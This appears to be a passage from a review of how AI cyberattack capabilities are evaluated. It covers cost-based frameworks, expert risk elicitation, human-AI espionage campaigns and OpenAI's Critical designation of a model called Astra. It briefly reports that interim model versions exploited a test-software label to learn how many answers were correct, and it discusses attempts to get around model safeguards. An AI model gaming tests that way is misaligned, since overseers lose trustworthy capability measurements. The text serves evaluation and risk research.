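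These failures support a claim of inability only if the tests capture skills that any route to a new threat would require. OpenAI calls the tests proxies, which is a weaker claim. Low scores can be misleading. On a test that OpenAI is retiring, Astra scored 0%, while the generally weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. OpenAI also found that some interim versions of the model had used a label in the test software to work out how many answers were correct.

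### Asking what an attack costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead asked which stages of an attack take the most resources and whether AI reduces the resources needed. They didn't need to decide whether a model can carry out an attack alone, because making one stage easier helps an attacker who does the rest by hand.

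The method has four steps. The researchers first chose a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. It contains seven types of attack, drawn from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and from records of other incidents. They then used incident data and experts' estimates to find bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers much time, effort or expertise. Next, they chose tests for those stages. The last step is to combine the results into a score for how much the model reduces the time, effort and expertise that attacks require.

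The importance of a stage depends on its share of the total cost. If a stage accounts for a fraction f of the cost and AI makes it k times cheaper, then

new cost / old cost = (1 − f) + f/k

Suppose an attacker spends 60% of their budget on finding and exploiting a weakness and 10% on studying the target. Making the first stage ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 54%, while making the study of the target free would cut it by only 10%, even though a test of that skill alone would show a larger improvement.

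The researchers tried the framework on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, using 50 private capture-the-flag tasks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% on tasks about avoiding detection and 6% on tasks about exploiting weaknesses. They concluded that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

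However, success on a capture-the-flag task does not measure how much the model would save an attacker. The results for Gemini consist of success rates and a colour chart of potential savings, with no estimate in hours or money. The model could issue only 30 commands per task, which would hold back a model that improves by trial and error. The recorded cases include only what Google could observe, so an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer may not appear among them.

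The basket also needs frequent updating. Eighteen months later, Irregular found almost the opposite of Gemini's pattern in Astra, which succeeded every time on short exploitation tasks but only about half the time on evasion. The tasks and models differ, so the two results don't show a trend, but a defender who planned around Gemini's weaknesses in 2025 would have had the wrong priorities for Astra.

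### Asking experts for a probability

At the non-profit SaferAI, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to convert test scores into risk directly. Their scenario is a criminal group's attack on a large American company. It has six parts, which can be multiplied together:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(gaining access) × P(malware works) × P(reaching the goal) × damage per success

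The study covers only the fourth part, the chance that the group successfully develops and deploys malware. Forecasters in an earlier study had put this chance at 25% without AI. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five CyBench tasks that had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI model could solve. They then discussed and revised their estimates.

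The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

These figures come from only five experts. The researchers invited 20, but seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those for misunderstanding what was asked. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes per task. Because the tasks became steadily harder, some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Participants also asked what defences the company had and whether the model could solve a task every time or just once, and they made different assumptions about these points.

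The experts worked in two groups. On the fourth task, one group's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, and the other's were both 33%. The first group thought a model able to solve such a task would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought real malware development involves many connected problems, which isolated puzzles don't test. The five estimates average 48%, a figure none of the experts had proposed.

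The two groups' probability estimates reflect the same disagreement about short tasks and full operations. If nothing else in the scenario changed, expected damage would be multiplied by 2.3 under the first group's estimates and by 1.3 under the second's. But a model that helps with malware would probably help with other parts of the scenario too. If it raised the number of attempts and each of the three probabilities by 50%, expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1).

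A fuller version of the method would cover those other parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes models with tens of parameters, and experts estimate each one at five levels of AI capability. With 30 parameters, that means 150 estimates in each of two rounds. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but most of the numbers are still opinions. Murray and colleagues think more capture-the-flag tasks won't reduce the disagreement, and recommend more direct evidence such as uplift studies.

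### People can fill the gaps

A model doesn't have to complete an operation alone to cause harm. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a state-sponsored group had Claude Code do an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Models at that time rarely got past the first flag of AISI's early range. An evaluator who asked only whether a model could complete such an attack by itself would have answered no, even though the group was already using a model in its attacks.

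The 2024 template partly covers this, because its scenarios concern a person who uses the model. But it measures the help by whether a weaker attacker reaches the level of a stronger one. A state-sponsored group presumably has skilled people already and gains more output per person. If the AI did 80–90% of the labour, each operator could handle five to ten times as much. The claim that a model cannot raise anyone's skill level could therefore be true even if the model greatly reduces the labour that large campaigns need. Goemans and colleagues list larger and more frequent attacks among the questions for future work.

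The campaign is one case, and the 80–90% figure is an estimate by the company that supplied the model. That figure also doesn't show what the group could have done without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues' 12,000 cases are broader evidence that people use AI for parts of an attack. The published examples include researching known weaknesses, improving scripts and writing more persuasive messages. But the cases are attempts, so they don't show how often the AI's help made an attack succeed.

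People can also fill a gap only if they have the skills for it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, nearly all the novices with AI failed to complete the core tasks. The objection is therefore strongest for skilled groups attacking computers and weakest for beginners working with living material.

### Patience, preparation and defenders

People who doubt that test results carry over to real attacks can point to the work an attacker must do before and after the part a test covers. The attacker has to choose and study targets, and may have to stay hidden for months. In a paper written as a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang argues that evaluators should describe the attacker they have in mind before they design a test. The description should specify six attributes, including how long the attacker keeps pursuing the goal.

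For cyberattacks, Zhang uses figures from the security firm Mandiant on how long intruders were inside a network before anyone detected them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, but 39% lasted more than a month, and 6% more than a year. For physical attacks, Zhang uses a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, only 272 of which had usable dates. In a quarter of those 272, planning took 20 days or less, and in 98% it ended within three years.

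One dataset measures active intrusion and the other measures preparation, and Zhang treats both as rough proxies. Neither measures operations that use AI, but both cover periods far longer than most tests. Most attempts on a cyber range last hours or days, so a success there doesn't show that a model could keep access for a month while a company tries to remove it.

But patience can also help the attacker. Someone with six months can wait for a better opportunity, learn from a failed attempt and try the next model when it comes out, so a short test that ends in failure may underestimate what they can do. The detection times don't clearly favour defenders either, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took only about 15 hours, though a model may be easier to notice than the intruders in Mandiant's data.

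### How OpenAI reached its Critical designation

OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra before these questions were settled. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had not yet claimed that the model had them, but the failure of the inability argument was enough for it to pause internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls.

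Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) claimed that Astra met the threshold. Its evidence was the ExploitBench scores and the expert-led tests in which Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The browser attack got past the protective layer that Irregular had switched off in one of its own tests.

Astra needed to meet only one of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical. The first requires successes against *many* hardened systems without human intervention, but the post describes one browser and one operating system, and doesn't explain how much the experts guided the model. The published evidence therefore supports the claim that Astra can succeed under these conditions, but falls somewhat short of the full definition. The Zero Energy results, which are more relevant to the second condition, came out three months later.

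A developer doesn't need proof to justify stronger safeguards, however. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss that the safeguards would prevent in that case and C their cost, the safeguards are worthwhile when

p × L > C

If a loss would be 100 times as large as the burden of acting to prevent it, a probability of loss above 1% is enough to justify acting. By that standard, OpenAI was right to act on 7 August, before it had the stronger evidence.

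OpenAI gave up the claim that Astra cannot do serious harm when it made the designation, so the case for releasing the model depends on safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around the cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. If ten attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. A customer would also face filters and monitoring outside the model, so the real chance should be lower. But to show that these layers are enough, OpenAI has to argue that attackers cannot get past them. This is another inability argument, and it relies on the failures of testers who may have less time, money or imagination than real attackers.
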